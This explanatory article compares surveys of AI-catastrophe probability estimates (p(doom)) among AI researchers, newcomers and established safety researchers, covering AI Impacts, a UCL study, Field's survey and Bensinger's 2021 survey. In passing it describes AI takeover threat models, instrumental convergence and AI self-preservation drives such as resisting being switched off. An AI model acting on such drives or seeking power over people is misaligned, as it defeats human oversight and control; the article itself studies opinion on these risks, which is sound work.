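# What surveys show about AI catastrophe estimates among newer and established safety researchers

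## What the estimates measure and who counts as new or established

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people in the field think that harm could include human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, and they often estimate the probability of such an outcome. This probability is informally called p(doom), a term that came from the rationalist community. That community is a loose network of people, many of them users of the web forum LessWrong, who like to state their beliefs as probabilities.

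Some early thinkers in AI safety give very high estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Researchers who publish on AI in general mostly give low estimates, with a median of 5% in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Do people who join the safety field end up near the early thinkers' estimates, those of AI researchers in general, or neither?

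Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, thought that a fair number of people were more frightened than they needed to be, and that too much deference to Yudkowsky and a few other visible figures might be an important cause. Some of this deference could be indirect, through "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who have already deferred. He worried most about new community members, because they may rely more on famous names and know less about the range of views in the field. His evidence was his own impression and some anecdotes. Surveys could provide better evidence if the people who run and read them know what the estimates refer to and who counts as new.

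### One word for several probabilities

A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its future. People often give a p(doom) without saying which outcome they mean, by what date, or on what assumptions.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), published an itemised estimate in April 2023. The forum post *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* charts it. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, with 15 points for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for a later takeover by smarter systems that the first ones build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete,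 with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. That total combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without takeover and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments made during rapid change.

On a single day, the same man's p(doom) was 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the question. Two people who agree with him on every item could therefore give answers more than 20 points apart in two different surveys. The word "irreversibly" can also affect the answer. One reader of the charts objected that a dictatorship that lasts a thousand years and then ends is neither a good future nor a permanently ruined one, and it is not obvious how a respondent should classify it.

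Time limits have a similar effect. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about one in ten, including outcomes short of extinction. Although the two figures are similar, Ord's covers a longer period and more outcomes, which can only raise a probability. Hubinger's answer to Ord's question would therefore also be above 10%, and could be far higher. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complained that "p(doom)" can cover death from AI within 5 to 10 years or within 80 to 200, and noted that some people use it with no time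 limit at all.

Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that catastrophe by 2070 requires several things to happen in turn. In his short version, it must first become possible and affordable to build capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position. Building such systems so that they do not seek power over humans must then be much harder than building ones that do seek power but still look attractive to deploy. Finally, deployed power-seeking systems must disempower humanity. Multiplying the probabilities gave him an estimate of about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later.

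Nate Soares of MIRI worked through the same steps. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave them odds of about 85%, 95% and 95%:

0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Soares's 77% is his probability of catastrophe by 2070 through these steps, and he thought it a bit too low. Assuming the first step, that such systems become feasible by 2070, would remove the 0.85 and raise the answer to about 90%. Most of his hope came from the possibility that humanity has more time than he expected. When Carlsmith asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) arriving after 2070, Soares said that the odds would be much better. An estimate that assumes someone builds AGI therefore depends on when they build it, and also on what people do in the meantime. In the discussion of his own numbers, Christiano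 raised his 15% for takeover by human-built systems to about 50% on the assumption that nobody makes any effort to prevent it.

The distinction between an independent impression and an all-things-considered view bears most directly on newcomers. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the arguments alone, while an all-things-considered view also gives weight to what other people believe. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, said in 2024 that his independent impression was above 50% and his all-things-considered figure was 10 to 20%. The forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* gives 42% and 17% respectively, and the writer attributes most of a recent rise in the second number to discounting his own reasoning less heavily than before. Deference lowered both men's estimates because the people they had in mind were less worried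 than they were. It could raise the estimate of a newcomer surrounded by admirers of Yudkowsky. If a questionnaire has space for only one number, nobody can tell which kind a respondent has given.

### Why the mean and the median part ways

The mean is the sum of all answers divided by the number of people, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted. If ten people answer 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 20, 95 and 98%, the median is 10% and the mean is 27%. Without the two highest answers, the median is still 10%, but the mean falls to about 9.6%.

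Estimates of AI risk tend to include many low answers and a few close to 100%. A mean of 27% may therefore not match any respondent's estimate, and a few extra pessimists can make one group look far gloomier than another. The median might hardly move if one newcomer in five adopted a founder's near-certainty and the other four kept their estimates, even though that would be an important change. Where a survey's organisers publish it, the share of respondents above a high threshold, such as 50% or 90%, is a better guide here than either average.

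### The founders do not agree

Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky recalls his own estimate being around 50% in the early 2010s. By 2022, Yudkowsky was publicly expressing a view that Garfinkel summarised as a virtually 100% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter wrote that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, gave a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter, though the article does not date the meeting. Anyone who adopted Yudkowsky's estimate in 2012 would therefore have adopted a much lower number than someone who did so ten years later.

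Soares has attached shorter and shorter time limits to his estimates. He first gave 77% by 2070. In October 2025 he said, in RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), that someone born that day had a better chance of dying from something AI does than of finishing high school. A year later, Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* quoted him as putting it at "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". These estimates are compatible, but they concern different questions, and he showed how he reached the figure only for the first.

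Other early figures gave much lower estimates. Ord put the risk at one in ten, Christiano put the chance of takeover at 22%, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a range of roughly 5% to 50% in reply to a LessWrong user in 2011. In percentage points, Ord is far closer to the median AI researcher than to Yudkowsky. If newcomers answer 20%, they are far from MIRI's estimates and very close to that of Christiano, who is also a founder by any ordinary use of the word. "The founders' number" therefore has to mean a named person's estimate, and the worry about absorption is mainly about Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI.

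Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) estimates. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (Raemon, 2025), a LessWrong post from August, reproduces his objections. He argues that a useful estimate would depend on what people do about the problem, and that people with the same number may have wildly different models of how events will go. He also argues that the intuitions behind the number are rough log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and that converting them to a percentage may distort them. On a log-odds scale, moving from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival is about as large a step as moving from 33% to 50%. He adds that most people have had no training in calibration, which means matching their stated probabilities to how often things turn out true, and that the number works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.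 He also denies that his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", which many readers took as a declaration of near-certain doom, gave any absolute number.

Several people who replied to Raemon were unconvinced. One thought the probability of AI takeover was a perfectly reasonable thing to ask about and could not see what Yudkowsky's replacement question meant. Their main complaint was that "doom" combines takeover, extinction and the loss of all future value. Clearer wording would fix that, but not the objection about models. A newcomer and a founder who both write 80% may share no reasoning, so a match in numbers is weak evidence that one learned from the other. A newcomer who treats the number as a badge of membership also has a reason to report one that fits. The data also leave out people who refuse to give a number. Neel Nanda, a prominent safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer a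 figure because he was not particularly confident in it and thought the habit of asking makes such numbers seem more important than they are.

### Measuring seniority and entry route

In this comparison, a newcomer is someone in roughly their first two years of AI safety work, including fellows and course participants. An established researcher has several years in the field or a leading role in an organisation. Few surveys record these exact categories, so readers have to rely on proxies.

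Years of experience are the cleanest measure, but it is unclear when to start counting. Some people read about AI risk for a decade before taking a paid job in it, and a machine learning professor may move into safety after twenty years of research but only six months of exposure to safety arguments. Role is easier to check, but leaders depend on funders and boards for their positions, and those funders and boards may favour certain views. Users of LessWrong and its sister sites earn points, called karma, when others vote for their posts. Karma rises with time and effort, and probably also with agreement, so a link between high karma and high estimates could mean that the community rewards pessimism. Self-description, such as respondents' ratings of how much they have thought about AI risk, has a related weakness, because people who find the danger alarming have more reason to think about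 it than people who quickly dismissed it.

Entry route is how a person came to the field, whether through machine learning research, through the rationalist or effective altruist communities (effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good), or through a fellowship, typically a few months of supervised research for people early in their careers. The routes overlap. A student may read Yudkowsky at sixteen, take a doctorate in machine learning and then join a fellowship, and a survey that allows only one answer would lose most of that history. Employer is a common but poor substitute for route, since people choose employers partly based on their views. Route is also likely to be correlated with seniority, because people who entered in 2010 had few ways in apart from the circle around MIRI and its writings, and there were many more by 2025.

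### What each answer predicts

The three possible answers lead to different expectations about what a well-designed survey would find.

| Where newcomers end up | Their answers | Change with time in the field | Differences by entry route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Yudkowsky and Soares | A median well above 50%, or at least a large cluster above 90% | A sharp rise soon after entry | Highest among people who came through the rationalist community |
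| Near the wider field | A median of about 5 to 10%, with few answers above 50% | Little or no rise after entry | Small |
| Near neither | A median between about 10% and 50%, with a wide spread | No necessary direction | Possibly larger than the differences by seniority |

These bands are rough and assume existential catastrophe with no short time limit. The bands in every row would be lower with Hubinger's ten-year limit on extinction.

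We can't infer much about Yudkowsky's influence from the level of newcomers' estimates alone. People who already feared AI may be more likely to join the field, so newcomers could have high estimates from the first day without anyone having persuaded them. Conversely, a group whose estimate rose from 5% to 20% in its first year would be in the bottom row of the table, even though it had moved well toward Yudkowsky's view. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they joined to separate these cases. To tell deference from persuasion, they would also have to ask for both the independent impression and the all-things-considered view. Newcomers who defer to Yudkowsky should give a higher figure for the second than for the first, whereas those convinced by his arguments should already give a high figure for the first.

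## The wider field: AI Impacts' surveys and Field's survey of AI experts

Most AI researchers do not work on safety, so their estimates are the baseline for judging whether newcomers to the safety field are unusually worried. The best source for these estimates is a series of surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Almost all of the 2023 questions match those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so readers can compare answers across those years.

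### What AI Impacts asked and what researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys. The summer 2022 survey had 738 participants, all of whom had published in the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The October 2023 survey added four more publication venues and had 2,778 participants. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 people were invited to the 2023 survey, so roughly one in seven answered. Respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML.

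Every respondent received a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that someone would eventually build it, they had to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

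Respondents also received one of several questions about catastrophe alone. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and in 2023 some people received a variant of the general version. In 2022, only 149 people answered the general version and 162 answered the version about control.

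| Edition | Question | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Extremely bad" among five outcomes | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad" among five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, variant of the general version | 655 | 5% | 41% |
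| 2024 | The three extinction questions combined | 1,489 | 10% | 51% |

A minority of researchers give no weight to catastrophe. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome a probability above zero, so at most 36% gave the bad one 0%.

AI Impacts collected answers for the current edition of its survey, the 2024 edition, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions of the extinction question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Respondents also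 expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than those in the 2023 edition did, giving it a 50% chance by 2042 rather than 2047.

The median for the general question therefore doubled in about fourteen months, but opinion probably didn't change much. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until half of them answer 10% or more, then jumps. If the three 2023 groups are pooled in proportion to their size, about 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, compared with 51% a year later. That small shift was enough to double the median.

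Grace and colleagues also found that seniority had little effect in 2023 on the probability people gave to an extremely bad outcome. Seniority here means standing in AI research in general, so the result cannot show how opinions change with time in the safety field. But it does suggest that if newcomers to safety differ from established safety researchers, career stage alone is probably not the cause.

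Earlier surveys that asked different questions produced lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers in which the median for the extremely bad outcome was 2%. They also cite a 2022 study in which 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats estimated the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The AI specialists gave a median of 3%, and a separate group of forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. That study asked only about extinction and set a deadline, so its estimates should be lower than AI Impacts'. AI researchers' median estimate is somewhere between 2% and 10%, depending on the wording and the year.

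When comparing the wider field with newcomers, the spread of estimates matters at least as much as the median. About one AI researcher in four now gives 25% or more. A safety fellow who gives 25% is above the median for the wider field, but hundreds of ordinary machine learning authors give similar or higher estimates, so Yudkowsky's influence isn't needed to explain the answer. Some prominent safety researchers give no higher an estimate. In video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026, Neel Nanda put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, while Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Nanda had declined to give another interviewer a figure. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that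 members of safety teams are overrepresented.

The 2024 data are limited as a current baseline because they were nearly two years old when AI Impacts published them and predate AI developments in 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it draws names.

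### The dispute over framing

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, and he argued that this framing itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If people who find the questions misguided tend to drop out, the results will also overrepresent people who find them reasonable.

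Grace answered critics of the survey's method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote before the 2024 results came out. She said that various misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the survey was, and that the group's own terse write-up of the 2022 edition may have been partly to blame. Grace and colleagues defended the method more specifically in the paper on the 2022 and 2023 editions. To measure framing effects, they gave random subsets of respondents different wordings of the same question, and the answers to the extinction questions were mostly consistent. They also checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups responded at similar rates. The questions did not push everyone toward pessimism, since 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

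This defence only partly answers Dietterich's complaint, which is that the questions mention extinction at all. Every wording mentions human extinction, including the question with five outcomes, which uses it as the example of "extremely bad". The experiment therefore compares one question about extinction with another.

One comparison within the 2023 data supports him a little. The five-outcome question produced lower answers than the general extinction question, with 38% of respondents giving the bad outcome 10% or more, compared with 47% for general extinction. It should have produced higher ones, because it assumes that someone builds high-level machine intelligence and because "extremely bad" can include disasters other than extinction or disempowerment. Having to fit the disaster into the same 100% as four other outcomes, two of them good, seems to have lowered some people's estimates.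 The difference is large enough to move a median from 10% to 5%, but too small to make a field that dismisses the risk look like one that takes it seriously.

Wording had much larger effects on the respondents' forecasts of dates. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, even though occupations are more or less made up of tasks. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Researchers who are this unsure about dates may be just as unsure about extinction. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

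### Why 3% and 10% can both be right

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They argue that asking for a probability of extinction reveals little about how varied and uncertain researchers' views are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They instead asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Elizabeth Gibney covered the result in Nature in April 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

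The team collected names from AI papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review. They drew 99,516 authors at random from about 165,000 who had posted papers between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed them in June and July 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey, but only 5,318, or about 5.3% of those invited, finished it. The final dataset contains 4,260 people. Since 77% of them work in universities or research organisations, Intelligibberish is wrong to describe them as the people "actually building the systems".

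The researchers sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Since even the most common worry reached only about 11%, 3% is less negligible than it sounds. Another 4.0% of answers fell into a separate category, "alignment and control", which included a worry about using AI for increasingly high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with human interests. Many safety researchers would count that as part of the same problem. Together the two categories cover at most 7% of answers, and less if some answers fell into both.

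The two surveys also measure different things. Suppose a hundred researchers each think there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction, and each is certain that AI will spread false information during the next election. All of them might name misinformation as their greatest worry. AI Impacts would then report a median of 10%, and the London team would report that nobody put existential risk first. Conversely, someone who puts extinction at 2% may still worry about it most because it is so much worse than the alternatives. A person's greatest worry depends on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and how much of it they see in their own work.

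AI Impacts' respondents also ranked misinformation well above a loss of control to AI when asked how much concern each of a list of scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In the 2024 edition, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, Portfolio reports. The figures for the two scenarios in which powerful AI systems have the wrong goals were 46% and 43%. Yet half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from a concern rating whether people find a scenario likely, disastrous or both.

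Another study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), deliberately separated these components. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts separately rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks and their overall concern about each. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. Because "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, these percentages are not estimates of p(doom).

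The London survey is therefore good evidence that existential risk is not what most AI researchers think about first, but weak evidence about how likely they think it is. In her own account of the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, one member of the team wrote that the results suggest they are not. That conclusion is too strong, because the question asked only about researchers' single greatest worry.

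People choose a field partly because of what worries them most, so a new safety fellow who ranks existential risk first may have the same p(doom) as a machine learning researcher who ranks misinformation first. If so, joining the safety field reflects different priorities and doesn't require a change in p(doom).

### Field's survey and the vocabulary of AI safety

None of these surveys explains why some AI researchers are concerned and others are not. Severin Field looked for an explanation in what people know about safety research in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He ran the survey during a summer fellowship at ERA:AI in Cambridge, emailing it to 1,090 people, of whom 111 (about 10%) replied. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS. He also contacted about a hundred doctoral students, about twenty of his LinkedIn connections and the safety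 researchers on his fellowship.

Despite the title, Field reports no p(doom) estimates. He asked people to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He took the statements from 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI researchers, and he used the language model Claude to pick out the main objections to AI safety. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and engineering research than the best human scientists, a definition he took from Rob Bensinger of MIRI.

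| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

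Field concludes that AI experts' views cluster into two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Many people hold parts of both worldviews. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

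The groups differ most on whether risks are overstated and whether people could turn off a misbehaving system. They differ much less on whether advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation. On these answers, safety researchers differ from the rest mainly in how confident they are that people could stop such a system.

The safety group is also very small. Field says that 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, which would be ten people out of 111, but the group's average ratings on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, as they would be if seven people had answered. Most of the group came from the ERA:AI fellowship, which makes them newcomers in the sense used here. This handful of fellows was far more worried than the academics, but their answers don't show whether they were already that worried when they applied.

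Field also asked how familiar people were with certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. For example, avoiding being switched off and gaining resources would help a system achieve its goal whether that goal was curing a disease or making money. The idea is central to many arguments that AI could take over, because it implies that a system could be dangerous without anyone having given it a harmful goal.

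According to Field's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The remaining 16% or so knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of the term. Familiarity was still low, especially among academics, 70% of whom had at most heard of it.

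Respondents who knew AI safety terms were less likely to dismiss the risk. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others. Field's figures suggest a weaker link between unfamiliarity and low concern than the strong one he describes. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

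Field favours the explanation that knowledge of safety research raises concern. He suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, and recommends that safety researchers explain their basic concepts first. If he is right, newcomers' estimates should rise as they learn, and a high estimate after a fellowship might reflect a better understanding of the problem.

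Alternatively, people who are already worried may seek out the literature and learn its terms there. Field's sample gives this some support, because 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, far more than knew the name for the reasoning behind it. It seems that people can arrive at the idea without the vocabulary. The correlation of −0.23 may also be largely due to the seven safety fellows, who knew the terms and were very concerned. In a sample of this size, they could produce much of it even if familiarity made no difference among the academics and engineers.

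Field ran a small experiment that could have helped decide between the two. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: a passage on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that does not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts about danger had much the same effect as the WIRED article. Field takes this to suggest that the two worldviews are robust and that people may resist changing their minds.

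That conclusion is too strong for the data. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the part of the survey after the reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, whereas newcomers on a fellowship spend months with the arguments and with people who believe them.

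## Bensinger's 2021 survey: estimates by organisation

Field heard from only about seven safety researchers and did not ask them for probabilities. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI had asked a larger group for probability estimates. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports answers from 44 of the roughly 117 people he tried to reach (about 38%). Many named their employer, so readers can compare MIRI's estimates with those of other safety organisations.

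### Who received the survey and what it asked

Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, some of whom went on to form Anthropic. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley passed it to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of work on them. The figure of 117 is approximate. At OpenAI, for example, a staff member posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members and guessed how many of them met these criteria.

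In both questions, respondents estimated the probability that the future will be worth "drastically less" than it might have been. In question 1 the cause was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and in question 2 it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

For question 1, Bensinger told respondents to compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that puts a huge effort into technical safety. His example was ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, who work on the problem for 200 subjective years before anyone builds AGI. Suppose a respondent puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI at 40% but thinks companies would ignore the researchers' findings in half of those cases. That person should answer 40% to question 2 and about 20% to question 1.

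Some respondents instead gave a higher number for question 1. One of them reasoned that such a massive research effort might also fix coordination failures between countries or companies, which have little to do with whether an AI system obeys its owners.

Neither question exactly measures p(doom). Both lack a time limit, and question 2 leaves out disasters in which AI does exactly what a dictator wants. The answers also depend on how respondents interpreted "drastically less". Bensinger said in the discussion that he would count the loss of 10% of the galaxies humanity could reach as an existential catastrophe, whereas Ord reserves the term for cases in which most of humanity's potential is gone. The survey's title mentioned existential risk, which probably led most respondents to assume the usual meaning.

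Several respondents explained how much their answers depended on how they read the question. One who gave 50% to question 2 said they would give about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another gave 56% but would have given 38% on a literal reading. Many also described their numbers as uncertain or unstable.

### The answers by organisation

Across all respondents, the mean was about 30% for question 1 and 40% for question 2, and the medians were 20% and 30%. One person answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%. Bensinger published the breakdown by employer in replies to readers.

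| Employer named | Respondents | Question 1, mean | Question 1, median | Question 2, mean | Question 2, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Any other organisation | 22 | 19% | 10% | 28% | 26% |
| None | 17 | about 33% | not published | 45% | 35% |
| All respondents | 44 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The 33% can be calculated from the other means for question 1. The 22 people in the second row include those at OpenAI, whose mean for question 2 was about 21% and median was 26%. No respondent named DeepMind as their organisation.

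The five people who named MIRI raised the overall mean for question 2 by about five percentage points. With them, it is

(5 × 0.80 + 22 × 0.278 + 17 × 0.446) / 44 ≈ 0.40

and without them it is

(22 × 0.278 + 17 × 0.446) / 39 ≈ 0.35

One of the 17 people who named no employer gave ranges instead of single numbers, but leaving that person out changes neither result.

MIRI staff may have raised the overall mean by more than five points. Bensinger sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, so up to 12 more of them could be among the respondents who named no employer. That group's mean was 45%, between MIRI's and everyone else's. If the group were a mixture of MIRI staff averaging 80% and others averaging 28%, about a third of it, or five or six people, would be from MIRI. MIRI staff would then have raised the overall mean from 28% to 40%, and about ten or eleven of the 17 would have answered, a much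 higher response rate than among the rest. There is no direct evidence for this, and worried people at OpenAI or FHI may have preferred not to name their employer.

Bensinger checked whether MIRI staff were overrepresented among respondents. They made up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, a small difference. He could not count MIRI staff who responded without naming an employer.

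The five MIRI respondents disagreed. Their median for question 2 was 70%, so three of them gave 70% or less. Their mean was 80%, so the other two must have given roughly 90% or more. The typical MIRI respondent in 2021 therefore thought there was a substantial chance that things would go well, and only a minority came close to the certainty that Yudkowsky expressed publicly a year later.

People who named other organisations were still far more worried than AI researchers in general. Their median for question 2 was 26%, compared with 5% for the "extremely bad" outcome in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. The wording explains some of that gap, because a future can be drastically worse than it might have been without being extremely bad, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Without MIRI, safety researchers' estimates therefore fall between Yudkowsky's and those of AI researchers in general. A 2020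 survey of a similar population produced lower estimates, partly because it included fewer MIRI staff.

### A prediction that failed

Bensinger ran the survey because of an argument about Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which he thought was too low. In that argument he quoted a prediction he had made in 2017, after talking to a researcher he trusted outside MIRI. It was that at least four in five safety researchers across MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI and CHAI would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to question 1. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, offered to bet against the prediction.

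Of the 19 respondents who named one of those organisations and described themselves as technical or strategy researchers, 11 (58%) gave estimates above 10%. Bensinger needed 16, so Shah would have won. Bensinger called the result "a far cry" from his prediction. He thought it at least partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but he took it as evidence against his original claim and said he should have hedged more when he repeated it.

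He could not tell how much each contributed to the miss, because nobody had asked the same question in 2017. Shah thought the claim had probably been wrong in 2017 too, though he was less sure. The result also depended on the exact threshold. At least eight of the 44 respondents answered exactly 10% to question 1, and at least two of them were among the 19. If Bensinger had predicted "10% or more", the share would have been at least 13 of 19, or 68%.

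Much of the support for Bensinger's claim came from his own colleagues at MIRI. MIRI's mean and median for question 1 imply that at least four of its five respondents gave more than 10%. If all five were among the 19, which is likely because he sent the survey to MIRI's research team, only six or seven of the other 14 gave more than 10%. He had expected estimates above 10% to be almost as common elsewhere as at MIRI, but about half of the researchers elsewhere gave one.

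Effective Altruism Forum readers tended to guess too low. Bensinger invited them to predict the results before he published them, and five of the six people who guessed the median for question 1 put it between 5% and 15%, when it was 20%. One of them expected a mean of 40% from MIRI staff and 7% from everyone else. Among respondents who named an employer, the actual means were 70% and 19%. People who had followed these debates closely were therefore often wrong about what safety researchers believed, and newcomers who learn what the field thinks from conversation could easily pick up a number that is too high or too low.

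Bensinger (2023), in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, used the same survey to make the field sound more worried, writing that 91% of researchers on long-term AI topics had given a double-digit probability to question 2. The 91% is compatible with the earlier 58% because it is for a different question, counts answers of exactly 10% and apparently covers all 44 respondents instead of 19. But the post lists DeepMind among the researchers' employers, although no respondent had named it, and leaves out FHI, whose staff did answer.

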